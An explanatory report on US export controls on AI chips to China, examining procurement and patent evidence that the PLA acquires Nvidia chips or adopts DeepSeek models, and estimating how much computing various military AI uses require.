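# Restricting AI chip sales to China: whether it could slow military AI, and how experts identify the chips that matter

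## AI chips, export licences and China's military use of AI

The United States requires companies to get a government licence before they export the most capable AI chips to China, and from October 2022 until January 2026 its policy was to refuse most applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic of AI models. The American company Nvidia designs the best known, including the H100 and H200. AMD, also American, sells the MI325X, and the Chinese company Huawei has its own Ascend series.

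The stated reason for restricting chip sales to China is mainly military. In the rule that began the policy, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, to improve autonomous systems for radar, jamming and electronic warfare, and to do the calculations behind nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also cited the surveillance of Chinese citizens. Since January 2026 the bureau has been willing to consider sales of chips as powerful as the H200, and it defends that change on security grounds too. Judging between the two positions requires knowing what the chips do, how a licence works, and what the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, wants from AI.

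### What an AI chip does

An AI model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers. To produce an answer, a computer turns the user's input into numbers, multiplies them by the parameters in the first layer, adds up the products, and repeats the process with the results in each later layer. Most of the steps within a layer do not depend on one another, so a machine can do thousands of them at once. A laptop's processor has a few versatile cores that carry out varied instructions quickly. An AI chip is much less versatile, but it has thousands of small arithmetic units that work side by side. An H100 chip can do about a quadrillion (10^15) operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so a figure for a chip's speed means little without the length of the numbers.

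An AI chip needs to move data quickly as well as do fast arithmetic. A model's parameters are stored in memory beside the processor, and the chip fetches them repeatedly. If its memory bandwidth (how fast it can move data to and from that memory) is low, the arithmetic units sit idle. When a job is too big for one chip, low interconnect bandwidth (the rate at which chips can pass data to one another) causes the same problem.

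Training, or building a model from data, is such a job. The developer starts with parameters that are more or less random, feeds in a batch of text, and has the model predict each next word. The computer compares the predictions with the real text, works out how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts all of them slightly. It repeats this over trillions of words. Inference, or running the finished model, involves only the prediction step. The parameters stay fixed, and the model makes one pass through them for each piece of a word it writes.

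Training Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters that the American company Meta published in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A single H100 at full speed would need about 1,200 years to do that many. Meta used roughly 16,000 H100s, which would finish in about four weeks at full speed. But chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, and if they reach 40 per cent of their peak speed, the run takes about ten weeks. The chips also have to be linked, because they share out the data and the model and must combine their corrections at every step before the next can begin. Slow links therefore delay the whole group. Developers have since built clusters several times as large.

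Running one copy of the same model takes far fewer chips. Its 405 billion parameters take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) each. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes and an H200 holds 141, so the model fits on eleven H100s or six H200s. A model of 7 billion parameters needs only 14 gigabytes and fits on one good graphics card. Total demand for inference can still be very large, because each copy serves a limited number of users at a time, and an organisation that wants to search satellite images around the clock needs many copies.

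An army that wants to train its own frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, needs thousands of linked chips for months. But if a civilian company has already trained a good model and made it open-weight, so that anyone can download its parameters, the army can run it on a few machines. Export controls that withhold chips only from the army would then do little, because the company has already done the training.

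### How an export control works

American export controls start from the Commerce Control List, which describes goods by their technical properties rather than by brand. The 2022 rule added one entry for high-performance chips and another for the computers and circuit boards that contain them. An exporter can therefore check a chip against the list without knowing anything about the buyer, but a manufacturer can also use the list to design a chip that falls just short of the listed specifications.

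If a product is on the list for a given destination, the exporter must apply for a licence. The authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers inside a foreign country. BIS also claims authority over some goods made entirely abroad with American technology or software. Without that claim, the controls would miss many chips, since factories in Taiwan make most of the chips that American companies design.

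Officials may approve or refuse a licence application, depending on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve, while under case-by-case review they weigh each application on its merits. The second round of rules, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), added a presumption of approval for many other destinations but kept the presumption of denial for China and other countries under an American arms embargo. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), a lawyers' briefing, before November 2026 exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, and to any company anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China or another embargoed country.

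The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved H200-class chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The bureau expected about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default. The change applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. The same chip still faces a presumption of denial if a dealer re-exports it to China from a third country, or if the customer is a Chinese company's data centre abroad. Applicants must also certify, among other things, that the sale does not breach the separate controls on military buyers and military uses.

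Those separate controls look at who receives a product and what for. The Entity List names organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods. In 2022 BIS tightened the terms for 28 Chinese organisations already on it. Four of them had links to supercomputers that American officials believed China used in nuclear explosive work; five worked on very large supercomputers and had military ties; seven more had supported the Chinese military or its weapons programmes. The same rule required a licence for certain goods on their way to any supercomputer in China, whoever owned it. (The Pentagon keeps its own list of Chinese military companies, under section 1260H of a defence law, but a place on that list does not by itself bar exports.)

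Controls on buyers and uses depend on someone knowing who the buyer is and what the buyer will do. In its 2022 rule, BIS noted that its existing limits on Americans' help to weapons programmes generally applied only when the person knew of the forbidden use, and that Chinese policy made such knowledge hard to get. The main argument for controlling sales of a product to the whole country is that this does not require such knowledge. The main drawback, for the same reason, is that it also restricts a great many civilian buyers.

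### Intelligentized warfare and military-civil fusion

"Intelligentized" is an awkward translation of the Chinese *zhinenghua*, roughly "made intelligent". China's 2019 defence white paper described war as moving quickly towards an "informatized" form, with intelligentized warfare "on the horizon", as translated in the Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the "New Era"*. Analysts at NIDS, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, saw the phrase as a sign that the PLA's idea of war was changing.

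Intelligentised warfare has no official definition. *中国軍が猛進する｢智能化戦争｣と新たに掲げる第3の作戦｢控制戦｣の実態*, an October 2026 article in the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai, presents as representative a definition by Li Minghai, a senior colonel who teaches at the PLA's National Defence University. Li describes a single, integrated war on land, at sea, in the air, in space, and in the electromagnetic, cyber and "cognitive" domains (the last being people's beliefs and judgement). An army fights this war with intelligent weapons and matching tactics, supported by a network of connected devices. Since 2020 the Communist Party has told the PLA to pursue three things together: mechanisation, which seems to mean modern equipment; informatisation, which resembles what American officers call network-centric warfare; and intelligentisation. So the PLA is adding AI to a force that is still replacing old equipment.

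The US Department of War's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), described the PLA as still working out its theory and doctrine and experimenting with AI for drones, intelligence analysis, advice to commanders, cyber operations and propaganda. Much of what Chinese companies exhibited in 2024 was modest. Unmanned systems on sale with "AI" features generally still needed people to programme fixed targets in advance or fly them by remote control. That evidence is two years old, and AI has changed a great deal since. But China's leadership still describes an intelligent military as a goal. *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026) reported that in July 2026 President Xi Jinping told the PLA to "gradually build an intelligent military system".

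The Pentagon considers advanced chips the "implied foundation" of this ambition, inferring this from Chinese plans rather than from a Chinese statement about chips.

Military-civil fusion, the policy that connects these plans to civilian companies, is meant to move technology and resources in both directions between the armed forces and the civilian economy. Xi made it a national strategy in 2015, and in 2017 he put himself at the head of the commission in charge of it. According to the Department of War, the PLA can take up recent AI work by companies and universities through conferences, research funding, industry associations, state laboratories and industrial parks. Chinese leaders have since made the policy part of a broader programme with a longer name, so the absence of the phrase from a recent speech is weak evidence that the policy has ended.

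Most English-language accounts of military-civil fusion come from the American government, which has a case to make, but some evidence comes from the PLA itself. Researchers at CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, read the PLA's published requests for AI proposals and found them surprisingly explicit about sensitive capabilities. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and the researchers thought the PLA was probably being open to attract commercial suppliers from outside the traditional defence industry. However, the Pentagon writes in its own report that state-owned enterprises still dominate the defence sector and have little incentive to become efficient, and that the party leadership was calling for new reforms to spur fusion as late as July 2024. The channels between commercial companies and the military seem to be real but to work unevenly.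 Not every Chinese technology company helps the PLA, but an American exporter usually has no reliable way to tell which ones do.

### The question

Could withholding certain chips slow this work, and how would one know which chips?

People have disputed from the start whether restricting chip sales would slow China's military use of AI. One person who commented on the 2022 rule told the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that Chinese military systems relied mainly on older chips made in China, and that if the military did need better ones for AI, China could probably develop them, though more slowly and at significant cost. BIS conceded that some weapons may not need the most advanced chips, but replied that such chips were critical for hypersonic missiles and for the supercomputers that help to design weapons. That reply concerns missiles and simulation more than AI. The critic, meanwhile,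 accepted that China would probably develop the chips more slowly, which is much of what the controls are meant to achieve, since they aren't expected to stop China permanently.

CSET's researchers argue that American hardware already helps the PLA to modernise. They point to signs that the PLA seeks American-designed chips and uses language models trained on them, and they expect looser controls to help it further. The Commerce Department defends selling chips on the grounds that American leadership in AI is itself a security asset. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in a 2026 BIS statement that H200 sales under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Both arguments could be right, in which case the choice would depend on which effect is larger.

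An export limit set too low stops ordinary trade and gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market, while one set too high lets through the chips that matter. A chip's speed alone does not show whether it matters, because a buyer can make up for slower chips by using more of them, though this uses more electricity and loses time moving data between chips. Identifying the chips that matter therefore depends on knowing what a military use requires, what China can already make, and how many chips of each kind reach China by any route.

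American policy has given several different answers in four years. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the long-term trend as one of expanding controls, "albeit in fits and starts", and the main dates bear that out:

- 7 October 2022: BIS issues the first controls on AI chips and supercomputers for China.
- 17 October 2023: BIS releases a second round of rules, which revises the technical limits and covers more countries.
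- January 2025: The outgoing Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme; in May the Trump administration announces that it will not enforce it.
- April 2025: The Trump administration requires a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China to fit the earlier limits.
- July 2025: The administration reverses course and tells Nvidia that it will grant H20 licences.
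- 8 December 2025: President Trump announces that the United States will allow H200 sales to China in return for a 25 per cent fee, as a legal briefing on JD Supra records.
- 15 January 2026: BIS moves chips up to the level of the H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- 19 November 2026: A BIS rule on remote access to chips in data centres abroad takes effect, and formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

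## How American chips reach Chinese military AI

Export controls on chips can slow Chinese military AI only if American chips contribute to it. In April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick of Georgetown's CSET argued in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that they contribute in two ways. The PLA gets American computing power directly when it buys chips or rents time on them. It benefits indirectly when it adopts AI models that Chinese companies have trained on American chips. The main example of the indirect route is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that makes open-weight models.

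To block the direct route, officials have to keep chips from military buyers and the firms that supply or rent to them. The indirect route is harder to block because officials would have to keep chips from a civilian company before it trains a model that the military later uses.

Most of the evidence for both routes comes from procurement documents. A PLA unit that wants a server publishes a request describing what it needs, takes bids, and announces a winner. The supplier then delivers the server, the unit uses it, and something engineers developed on it may enter service years later. Researchers can see the early steps because Chinese units post them online, but they can rarely see the later ones. A request therefore shows what somebody in the PLA wanted, and an award shows that a supplier agreed to provide it. Neither proves that the chips arrived, or that any weapon or command system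 in service depends on them. The records also omit classified purchases and include some purchases that were never completed.

### Buying chips and renting time on them

For *Silicon Twist*, published in June 2022, before the United States controlled AI chips, CSET researchers searched 66,000 purchase records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies had published in 2020. They found 24 contracts for 97 AI chips. American companies (Nvidia, Intel, Microsemi, and Xilinx, which is now part of AMD) designed nearly all of them, and the researchers found no orders for high-end AI chips of Chinese design. The study is poor evidence of how many chips the PLA bought, since only about one record in 2,750 was a contract for AI chips. It is better evidence of which chips the PLA preferred, because the PLA could probably have bought all 97 without anyone needing an American licence.

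The 2022 study also explained why controls on particular buyers were likely to fail. None of the seven suppliers was on an American control list, and the PLA often bought finished AI systems from universities and private companies that used American chips themselves. CSET recommended controls based on a chip's technical features instead, and BIS adopted controls of that kind four months later. But the study also warned that an embargo on chip exports to China would alienate American partners and endanger the American chip industry.

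The largest count since then comes from WireScreen, a firm that sells data on Chinese companies. According to WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), its analysts went through more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, and more than 540 of them named a particular model of chip. Nvidia's A100 appeared in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. (The A800 and H800 are versions that Nvidia modified to fit the 2022 rules, and BIS closed that loophole in October 2023.)

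These are counts of records, and one record might cover a single chip or a whole cluster. Some of the 177 A100 records are probably lawful purchases, because Nvidia could sell the chip in China until the autumn of 2022. Lawful purchases are less likely among the 58 H100 records, because Nvidia had barely begun to ship the H100 when the United States restricted it. Nearly all of those buyers must have wanted a chip that nobody could legally send them without a licence.

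The title of WireScreen's report claims more than its evidence shows. According to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026), the records document suppliers agreeing to deliver chips on the military's terms, but not the final delivery. John Costello, who wrote the WireScreen report, nevertheless told the newspaper that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. That is too strong, though it is unlikely that most of the firms that signed contracts with the military delivered nothing.

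The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a military research institute on the Entity List since 2019, could not complete some of its tenders for American AI technology after the controls of 2022 and 2023, and had to reissue them in another form. Costello thinks military buyers took about a year to adapt. They lowered some of their technical requirements and bought through new intermediaries, including shell companies.

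The biggest contract WireScreen found was for a cluster of 474 servers. The PLA's National University of Defence Technology bought it from Digital China, a listed distributor, for 396 million yuan (about $55 million), or about 835,000 yuan a server. In October 2026 another university with military ties paid slightly more than that for two H200s, so the servers in the cluster probably held either few chips or older, cheaper ones.

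The Cyberspace Force, the branch responsible for cyberwarfare and reconnaissance, was the largest buyer of American AI technology among the PLA's services. In January 2024 one of its units in Beijing requested four servers with A100 chips and required that they run hashcat, a widely used password-cracking program. Hashcat does not use AI, but it runs well on AI chips because they can process huge numbers of guesses at once. Even a military buyer's request for AI chips is therefore weaker evidence of military AI than it seems.

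*China's Military AI Wish List*, a 2026 CSET paper by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, overlaps with WireScreen's work. Its counts should not be added to WireScreen's, because the two groups probably read many of the same notices. The paper uses more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers picked these out of a larger set with keywords and a language model, translated them with the same model, and then read a large subset themselves. The PLA asked for chips from Nvidia and AMD, but the researchers left most requests about semiconductors for a later paper and did not count requests by type. They found no request for a major weapons system, and they say the documents do not show whether any project produced something that worked.

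Outsiders can't easily check this, because the requests are no longer online and the researchers chose not to identify them. If the PLA is removing requests, or has learned not to name Nvidia in them, a drop in the number found would be weak evidence that its demand for the chips had fallen.

McFaul and Bresnick describe some of what they say are hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to support infrared and electromagnetic modelling, presumably of how objects appear to heat sensors and radar. It planned to use two Chinese open-weight models, one from DeepSeek with 70 billion parameters and one from Alibaba with 32 billion. Another request, in July 2025, was for a server with H20 chips for a simulated "demonstration and verification system". A year earlier, a PLA unit had tried to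 rent 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer from a supplier able to provide Nvidia's A100 or its older V100.

The sixteen H100s in the first request could run eight copies of a 70-billion-parameter model, since each copy takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and fits on two chips. Training Llama 3.1 405B from scratch on the same sixteen chips would take about 75 years at full speed. The laboratory evidently wanted to use or adapt models that other people had already trained.

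The pattern is similar at universities that do military research. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's AI chips sought by Chinese labs with ties to military* identified at least seven universities seeking access to H200s, and more than 25 universities and laboratories using or seeking older Nvidia chips, in records going back to 2011. Bloomberg counted institutions that had, for example, done joint research with the PLA or transferred technology to the defence sector, but not those that had merely hosted military visits or recruiters. Many of those counted wanted a single server with eight chips, which Michael Deng, a technology analyst at Bloomberg Economics, said was enough to adapt a leading Chinese open-weight model for autonomous weapons development or cyber operations. Bloomberg could not tell whether any of the seven universities got H200s, and found no evidence that anyone had broken American export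 law.

By November 2026 there was firmer evidence for one of them. For Reuters' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, reporters reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from that year. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites, had bought two H200s through a local supplier. It belongs to the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities that specialise in defence research, and has been on the Entity List since 2001. In AFP's *Chinese university bought advanced Nvidia chips despite US curbs*, reporters described another purchase of two H200s and added that both notices had since vanished from the university's website. These are the university's 2026 deals with published prices:

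| Date of record | Buyer within the university | Deal | Price (yuan) | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Cybersecurity school | Eight H200s, rented for seven months | 441,700 | Reuters |
| January | Cybersecurity school | Eight H200s, rented for seven months | 441,000 | Reuters |
| April | Another institute | Time on at least 24 A100s | 375,000 | Reuters |
| 4 September | Cybersecurity school | Two H200s, bought | 796,000 | AFP |
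| 21 October | Management school | Two H200s, bought | 874,700 | Reuters |

The cybersecurity school rented H200s to fine-tune models (train them further for a particular job) and for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through rewards for good results. The April contract was for simulating structures and the flow of air or liquid. These awards are better evidence of access to the chips than a request, because Chinese law requires public buyers to verify that a supplier can fulfil an order before awarding it the contract. They are less certain evidence of military AI, since the October chips went to a management school, which seems unlikely to work on missiles.

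Price is one reason a university might prefer to rent. In October one H200 cost about 437,000 yuan. The cybersecurity school rented eight for seven months for almost the same amount, at about 11 yuan per chip per hour. Renting is also harder for export officials to detect, because the chips stay in a data centre and users access them remotely. The PLA rents on a larger scale. WireScreen found that the PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force had signed a 20-million-yuan agreement for hours on AI chips with Paratera, a listed Chinese company that resells computing time. At 10 yuan per chip per hour, the H800 price in one of the university records, that would pay for about 230 chips running continuously for a year.

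Other buyers in the Reuters records included Beihang University, another of the Seven Sons, which paid 489,000 yuan for four A800s in April. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) identified a state supercomputing centre as another buyer. The records seldom show where a chip came from, and some probably came through smugglers.

Patents offer rare evidence of how chips are used after delivery. In October 2025 Reuters reported finding 35 patent applications from the previous two years in which researchers at the National University of Defence Technology and the Seven Sons mentioned using A100s. In June 2025 the PLA's Rocket Force University of Engineering applied for a patent on a system that finds targets in images from aircraft or satellites, and stated that it had trained the model on A100s. Unlike a tender, this application shows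 that a military institution had the chips and trained a military model on them. But Reuters could not determine whether the chips had reached China before the controls began, and a patented system may never enter service.

There is good evidence that PLA units and military universities want American chips, and reasonable evidence that some of them get small numbers. Nobody has publicly traced any of these chips to a capability the PLA has fielded.

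### Adopting models that companies trained on American chips

After a Chinese company publishes a model, a contractor adapts it to a military task, and a PLA unit runs it on whatever chips it has. Those chips may be Chinese, so there may be no American hardware to find in the unit.

There is fairly strong evidence that the most important Chinese models so far were trained on American chips. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, noted in its *China Bulletin April 2 2026* that, according to industry reports, DeepSeek trained R1, the model that made it famous in January 2025, on Nvidia hardware. CSET's Sam Bresnick wrote in Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, train their language models on advanced American chips in data centres outside China.

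The PLA clearly wants these models. In 2025 Reuters found DeepSeek in a dozen tenders from PLA bodies and Alibaba's models in one. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published in October 2025, reports dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months that called for tools built on DeepSeek. Private rather than state-owned companies had won most of the contracts. These documents are a tiny share of the notices on the PLA's procurement platform, which posts around 25,000 a day.

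CSET's examples from 2025 show the range of uses requested for DeepSeek. In August a PLA unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate, extract information, answer questions, draft documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another request was for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. In March a unit in Anhui Province asked for a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks and defences) that would work with DeepSeek and other large models and support "intelligent penetration". A further request linked DeepSeek to propaganda and "psychological attack". Much of the August list is ordinary office work, while the command system and the cyber range are closer to what American officials worry about.

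Here too, the documents mostly record intentions. In February 2025 Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, unveiled a vehicle that it said used DeepSeek to perform combat-support tasks autonomously, but Reuters could not establish whether all the products in its review existed. Jamestown's analysts found some pilot projects and judged that adoption was at an early stage. They also reported that a senior engineer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, who had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said his team was already using DeepSeek in its research. Specialists at a PLA artillery academy warned that one version of DeepSeek's model sometimes assigned targets too aggressively, and Chinese defence research institutes complained that its developers had tested it on too few cases to be sure of the results.

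McFaul and Bresnick conclude from this that anything that slows China's commercial laboratories will also slow the PLA, because, as far as they know, those laboratories build the country's most capable models and the government does not. I think this reasoning is sound about the direction of the effect but much less informative about its size. DeepSeek's success also owed something to its engineers and, reportedly, to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, in this case an American one. With fewer Nvidia chips, DeepSeek might have produced a slightly worse model, or the same model some months later, and the PLA's flight-path analysis might have suffered very little.

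The 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in the H100 request is probably the one that DeepSeek made by retraining Meta's Llama. The PLA laboratory may therefore have started from an American model that anyone could download, and no restriction on chip sales would have kept that model out of China.

Chinese AI developers may also be becoming less dependent on American chips. According to the USCC's bulletin, DeepSeek purportedly relied on chips from the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon for its newer model. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, reportedly trains on Huawei chips. If Chinese laboratories can do without American chips, restricting them will have less effect on the models the PLA adopts.

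Much of China's AI industry still seems to prefer Nvidia's chips. For *$3 Billion In Chinese AI Projects At Risk After Nvidia CEO Resigns*, Reuters reviewed more than 150 Chinese notices, contracts and company disclosures in November 2026 and found projects worth over 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) built around Nvidia's restricted chips. That total includes buildings and power systems, as well as plans that may never be carried out. The projects are mostly civilian, so they bear on the indirect route to the military.

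### Would an army rely on a rival's chips?

Nvidia's main response is that the PLA would be foolish to depend on an American company. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, said that the Chinese military "simply can't rely" on American chips, and company spokesmen have compared the idea to the American military using Chinese technology. Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sensible, because a foreign government might have hidden something in a chip or might cut off supplies in a crisis. Nvidia also says that the quantities in the records are trivial, and that restricted chips would be useless to an army without Nvidia's software, support and maintenance.

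Some of the procurement evidence supports Nvidia's position. McFaul and Bresnick found that many of the PLA's requests demanded domestic technology, and Chinese regulations encourage the military to buy home-grown products. CSET found no orders for high-end Chinese AI chips in the 2020 records. By 2025, Jamestown's analysts were describing a private company, Shanxi 100 Trust, that had defence contracts worth tens of millions of yuan for hardware based mainly on Huawei processors. Sunny Cheung, a Jamestown analyst who read several hundred PLA tenders from 2025, told Reuters that the military was increasingly using contractors who claimed to use only Chinese hardware. Reuters could not independently confirm this.

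But a requirement for domestic technology doesn't always keep American chips out. WireScreen found military units asking for Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands such as Sugon and Inspur, so that the purchase looked domestic on paper. Some of the "domestic" requests that seem to support Nvidia's position may therefore be for Nvidia chips.

The patents also suggest that the institutions' researchers do not distrust Nvidia's chips on principle. The military-linked institutions filed 35 applications mentioning the A100 and 15 mentioning Huawei's Ascend chips over the same period. Some of the A100s were probably old purchases, which would partly explain Nvidia's lead, but researchers who distrusted the chips would have stopped using them. Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao, who leads a research centre at the National University of Defence Technology, told Reuters in 2024 that American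 restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree".

Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department official now at the American Enterprise Institute, told Bloomberg that PLA buyers ask for Nvidia chips because nobody makes better ones and there aren't enough Huawei chips for them to bid on. The USCC's 2026 annual report similarly found that Huawei's and Cambricon's chips still trailed the more advanced products from Nvidia and AMD, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026).

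Nvidia's argument that the PLA distrusts American chips too much to rely on them is persuasive for equipment it would take into battle, because a commander can't risk a targeting system that stops working in the middle of a war. The argument is weak for research, simulation, password cracking and fine-tuning, which account for most of the requests that researchers have described in detail. A laboratory that models infrared signatures, for example, can keep its machines off the internet, and it still has its results if Washington cuts off supplies. The records refute the claim that the PLA has no interest in American chips, but not the claim that it would avoid depending on them in combat.

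Even if the PLA distrusts Nvidia chips, it has little reason to avoid models that others trained on them. A hidden switch in a chip would not carry over to a model trained on it, and a PLA contractor can run the finished model on Huawei processors. Shanxi 100 Trust's business suggests that contractors already do this. The PLA could therefore stop buying Nvidia chips and still benefit from the ones that civilian companies use.

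## Which military uses need advanced chips

Withholding chips slows a military project only if the project needs more computing power than the PLA can get without them. Computing needs vary enormously. A drone can recognise a tank with a processor far weaker than an H100, while training one of the best models of 2026 takes roughly 200,000 H100s for three months.

Armies rarely publish how many chips their AI uses, so most estimates rest on indirect evidence. University contracts give some evidence about engineering simulation. Northwestern Polytechnical, for example, rented at least 24 A100s, which the Russian news site 72news.ru (2026) also reported. For running models in wartime, DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute 'bottleneck' that could hinder AI proliferation* gives the daily workload of an American targeting system. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body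 that tests AI models, published the time and cost of simulated cyberattacks in December 2026, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) summarises them. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of the research group Epoch AI estimates that a training run of 10^27 operations takes at least 200,000 chips.

Expressed in chips about as fast as an H100, the needs look roughly like this:

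| Use | Chips needed | Do China's own or older chips suffice? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target recognition on a drone or missile | A small fraction of one | Yes | Perry World House |
| Adapting an open-weight model for staff work | About ten | Yes, but more slowly | Bloomberg |
| Running a model for many users at once | Hundreds to thousands | Yes, in larger numbers | DefenseScoop |
| Simulating weapons and airflow | About ten for one engineering problem, thousands for a national supercomputer | Mostly, with coarser or slower results | 72news.ru |
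| Cyber operations | About ten for one attack | Yes, if someone has already trained a good enough model | Help Net Security |
| Training a frontier model of 2026 | 200,000 or more, for about three months | Only in part | Transformer |

### Target recognition and simulation

Software that picks out vehicles in video is small by current standards. A common object detector has a few tens of millions of parameters, about a ten-thousandth as many as Llama 3.1 405B, and does around 100 billion operations on each image. At 30 images a second, that comes to 3 trillion operations a second, or 0.3 per cent of what an H100 can do. A cheap processor that fits in a drone can run it, and Chinese companies make many such processors.

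Bresnick, who wants tighter controls, acknowledges in his Perry World House article that computer vision in particular does not necessarily need advanced chips, and that stricter controls would not endanger all of China's military AI. Isaac Harris, who runs a group that advises American security officials on AI, told Bloomberg that putting an advanced chip inside a weapon would be "a complete waste of money". He expects armies to use such chips in research and in large systems for targeting and managing data.

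Computer vision takes more computing when an intelligence service wants to watch everything. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone footage, and its ordinary computers were useless for this. According to Gregory Allen's CSIS report *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, Maven had to build its own infrastructure, which took a significant share of a budget that eventually passed $250 million a year. Allen concludes that armies need AI chips, and the PLA evidently agreed. But Maven began three years before Nvidia released the A100, with chips slower than those Huawei makes today. Its early history shows that a military needs AI chips of some kind, but gives little evidence on whether it needs the latest ones.

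It is less clear whether simulation needs advanced chips. Allen notes that the design of AI chips also suits detailed modelling of hypersonic missiles and nuclear weapons. These calculations usually need 64-bit numbers, which AI chips process much more slowly than shorter ones. Even so, 24 A100s can do about 230 trillion 64-bit operations a second, compared with about 280 trillion for the world's fastest supercomputer at the end of 2005, which an American nuclear weapons laboratory used.

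Engineers can always use more computing power for simulations. To calculate the flow of air around a missile, a computer divides the space into a grid and works forward in small steps of time. Halving the grid spacing gives eight times as many points and usually requires twice as many steps, so the work grows sixteenfold. An institute with too few chips can still do the calculation, but it gets a less detailed answer or waits longer, and may have to run more wind tunnel tests to compensate.

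### One server and a frontier training run

Take a PLA laboratory that has a single server with eight H200s and wants to fine-tune an open-weight model of 70 billion parameters. It has collected a billion tokens of military text. (A token is the word, or piece of a word, that a model handles at one time, so this is about 750 million words, or several thousand long books.)

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. The job therefore needs 6 × 70 billion × 1 billion, or 4.2 × 10^20 operations. An H200 can do 10^15 16-bit operations a second at its peak, so eight running at 40 per cent of peak do 3.2 × 10^15 a second and finish in about 36 hours. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, which by You's estimate is about three times as good as an A100. Eight old A100s would therefore need four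 or five days, and some extra effort to fit the job into their smaller memory.

A much quicker method leaves the model's own parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. MLPerf, an industry contest for AI hardware, includes a test of this method in which contestants adapt the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to a collection of government reports, as AMD's engineers describe in Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues (2026), *Reproducing AMD MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission Result*. In the results in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Sweeps MLPerf 6.0 Benchmark*, eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips took 5.6 minutes and eight of AMD's older MI300X chips took 28.6. According to the investor newsletter What The Chip Happened, the H200 takes 5.4 times as long as the GB300, or about half an hour. AMD's MI325X matched the H200 on the fine-tuning test in an earlier round, according to Genkina,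 in *Nvidia's Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark*.

The contest uses little data, and the companies' engineers prepare carefully for it, so a university laboratory shouldn't expect to finish in half an hour. Still, the GB300 finished only 23 minutes sooner than a chip released in 2023. A better chip mostly reduces waiting time for work on this scale.

Waiting does matter when a project involves many runs. Northwestern Polytechnical's cybersecurity school rented two sets of eight H200s for seven months, long enough for about 140 36-hour runs on each set. It also wanted the chips for reinforcement learning, which takes more computing because the model has to write out many attempts before it learns much.

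A commenter on the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that the leading American models of early 2026, by comparison, took about 10^27 operations. The commenter calculated that 200,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak 8-bit speed for three months would do about 1.3 × 10^27. This is an outsider's guess, but it agrees with You's minimum.

That run uses 18 million chip-days (a chip-day is one chip working for one day), 1.5 million times the 12 chip-days that the laboratory's fine-tuning uses. The laboratory would need about 6,000 years to complete the run on its single server.

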